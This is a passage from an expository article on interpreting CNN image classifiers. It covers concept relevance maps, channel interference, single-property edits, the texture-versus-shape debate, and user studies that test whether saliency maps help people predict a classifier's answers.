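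The resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed to the score through the channel, and the sum of the map's values measures how much the channel contributed. The maps for all channels add up to the ordinary map. For classifier A, all the relevance would appear in the map of the stripe channel.

Achtibat and colleagues identify what a channel stands for by collecting the images in which it received the most relevance and cropping them to the relevant parts. They chose relevance over activation because a strongly active channel may contribute little to the prediction. In one VGG-16, for example, four channels responded to buttons and keys. The two channels for round buttons counted toward the class "remote control", and the one for keyboard layouts counted against it. These roles were nearly reversed for "laptop". Labeling all four channels "buttons" would have been correct but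 would have hidden what separated the two classes.

The split can also reveal an important feature that the ordinary map understates. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted the head. CRP found channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but the dotted plumage on the body contributed most to the prediction. The dots probably looked less important because their relevance was spread over a larger area.

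Someone still has to look at the example images and name the feature, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names they chose are subjective. A channel may also respond to several features. They found one that helped a VGG-16 recognize safes by the white letters of a watermark but also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spider webs. After switching off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, they concluded that the watermark had helped the network recognize the safe but had not been decisive.

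### Patterns across many channels

A feature may also correspond to a pattern of activity across channels. Lee and Vijayan (2024), in *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, looked for such patterns at four depths of several networks. They used segmentation models rather than saliency maps to outline the object in each image. They then reduced the activations over the object to a 3 by 3 grid, compressed the values of all channels at each position to three numbers, and grouped the results into up to 1,000 clusters, which they call symbols.

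They then tried to predict which of 78 classes an object belonged to from its nine symbols alone, where guessing would be right about 1% of the time. For ResNet-18 with 1,000 symbols, accuracy was 22% after the first stage, 27% after the second, 47% after the third and 81% after the last.

The symbols therefore contain information about the class, and more of it at later stages. But a symbol that often occurs with tabbies could stand for stripes, color or both, and Lee and Vijayan do not assume that people can recognize what it stands for. Their result also does not show that the network uses the symbols. When they altered images to make the networks give wrong answers, the last stage's symbols still predicted the original class about as well as before, so whatever changed the networks' answers was largely missing from the symbols.

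### Interference between channels

Shu's 2026 study, whose map did well in deletion tests, complicates the idea that each channel contains one feature. When Shu traced single channels from the last stage back to the pixels, each picture showed most of the scene, though the pictures differed in texture, color and emphasis. Channels with positive weights for a class and channels with negative weights both showed the object and the background, and only their sum was concentrated on the object.

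Shu explains this as interference, which two channels are enough to illustrate:

| | Cat | Blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, weight +1 | 8 | 5 |
| Channel 2, weight −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Weighted sum | 4 | 0 |

Both channels respond to the blanket, but the classifier's weights cancel it out. Shu describes each channel's picture V_i as a multiple of a shared picture B plus a remainder δ_i, so that

Σ_i w_i V_i = B × Σ_i w_i C_i + Σ_i w_i δ_i

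where C_i is the amount of the shared picture in channel i. If the first sum on the right is close to zero, only the remainders are left. On average, one shared picture accounted for 77% of the channel pictures' energy (the sum of their squared values) for birds in a ConvNeXt-Base, and for 96% for cats and dogs in a ResNet-50.

On this account, the feature that decides the class may be a small difference between channels that look similar, and someone who examines the most active channels one at a time could miss it. However, Shu trained the method to reproduce the whole photograph, which may push each channel's picture toward showing the whole scene. With a mild penalty that favored more concentrated pictures, the method reproduced the photographs about as well.

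Removing channels from the network avoids some of this uncertainty. Shu ranked channels by how strongly their pictures concentrated on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed channels while the network classified other Birmans. With 70% removed, the probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the channels most concentrated on the tail were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83 when the order was random. The tail channels clearly mattered more than the others, but the experiment does not show whether the network used the tail's color, fur or shape.

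### Changing one property at a time

The direct test for a single image is to keep the region fixed, change one property within it, and measure the class score. For the tabby's flank, the results might look like this (the numbers are hypothetical):

| Edit inside the region | Score for "tabby" |
|---|---|
| None | 9.0 |
| Same stripes redrawn with the editing software | 8.8 |
| Stripes smoothed away, average color and outline kept | 4.6 |
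| Orange turned gray, stripes and brightness kept | 8.5 |
| Curve of the back flattened, fur kept | 8.3 |

The second row is a control, because editing can leave traces that affect the score by themselves. Compared with the control, removing the stripes lowers the score by 4.2 points, removing the color by 0.3, and changing the outline by 0.5, so the classifier relies mainly on the stripes in this image. If no single edit had lowered the score much, the classifier might have been able to use either of two properties, and one would have to change both at once to find out.

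Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, made such measurements on generated images, where they could change any property exactly. The images show two kinds of animal built from blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, color gave some additional information about the class. Block shape was correlated with the class but added no information, and the background was unrelated to it. The last column shows how much of the variation in the score's change a straight line explains, which is high only if the property pushes the score in a consistent direction:

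| Property changed | Answers that flipped | Median change in score | Explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 93% |
| Color | 7.1% | 0.89 | 75% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 31% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 1% |

The background changed the score almost as much as block shape did, but in no consistent direction. A moderate score change in one image is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned to use a property, so it is better to repeat the edit on many images.

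Editing whole images can show which properties a network generally relies on. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that networks trained on ImageNet mostly followed the texture. This would suggest that a bright flank means fur. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these images spread the texture over the background too, which gave it an advantage. They instead weakened one property at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained:

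| | Texture smoothed | Color removed | 3 by 3 pieces shuffled | 6 by 6 pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 92.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| People | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear, and that modern training reduces this reliance. But by their measures, smoothing with similar settings left about half of the texture, while shuffling 6 by 6 pieces left less than a fifth of the shape. Because the edits were unequal, the comparison probably exaggerates how much more the networks rely on shape than on texture, although other edits gave similar patterns.

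The feature a network relies on also depends on the subject of its images. Networks for medical images relied more on color, and networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A general tendency is therefore a poor guide to which feature a particular classifier used in a highlighted flank.

### What people can learn from saliency maps

If a map revealed the feature that a classifier uses, people who had studied such maps should be able to predict the classifier's answers. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants tried to predict one network's answers with the help of LRP maps. The maps improved their predictions, but participants were right only 60.7% of the time. They were right in 43.8% of cases where the network had missed an object and 49.2% of cases where it had reported an object that was absent, both below chance.

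Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people and three classifiers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw saliency maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. One group saw maps made without the classifier, to check whether any highlighting would help. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last session:

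| Maps shown during practice | Husky or wolf | Two plant families (leaves) | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Made without the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain derivative | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Across all sessions, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion helped significantly with huskies and wolves. The plain derivative, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped with leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

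The first classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal, so knowing the highlighted location was nearly enough to identify the feature. For the foxes, a map might highlight the ears of both species without showing which difference between them mattered. Colin and colleagues found that maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike. This fits the explanation, but the finding is based on three pairs of classes, and the researchers had chosen the fox images so that the network was wrong on half of them. Scores on the deletion test did not predict which maps would help.

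Achtibat and colleagues asked participants whether a black border around an image had influenced the classifier. They trained one network that used the border and another that did not. With Grad-CAM, participants recognized the influence in 75% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 53%. With CRP maps and example images, the figures were 89% and 73%. With integrated gradients, they were 54% and 50%, about the same as guessing, yet participants who saw these maps were the most confident in their answers. All participants knew which cue to look for, so the study does not show whether they could have discovered it themselves.

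Sixt and colleagues asked 240 participants to judge whether each of five properties of the block animals mattered to the classifier. One group saw only images sorted by the classifier's score, and 81% of its answers were correct. A second group saw images altered to raise or lower the score, and 84.5% of its answers were correct. The overall difference was not significant, but the second group identified color more often (82% against 59%).

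The third group saw highlighted regions from an intermediate layer with an 8 by 8 grid. These regions marked automatically discovered concepts and were not saliency maps for the class, but they pose the same problem of interpretation. This group answered 32% of questions correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The highlights often covered the whole animal, and participants could not tell whether the relevant feature was its legs, its color or its shape.

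Several newer studies give people tasks they can complete without knowing which feature the classifier used. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants name an object from a heatmap and a masked image, which tests whether people can recognize the visible part. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants work out which object in an image a map refers to. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether maps gave enough information and inspired trust, but the border study suggests that confidence is a poor measure of whether people answer correctly.

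In two other studies, participants judge or describe the feature itself. In *DEXTER* (2025), participants compare a highlighted area with a generated image and say whether the two share a color, shape, texture or material. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants receive three hints about a visual element that part of a network responds to, mark where it is most pronounced in another image and describe it. A correct description would identify that element, but one would still have to change it in the image to learn whether the class score depends on it.
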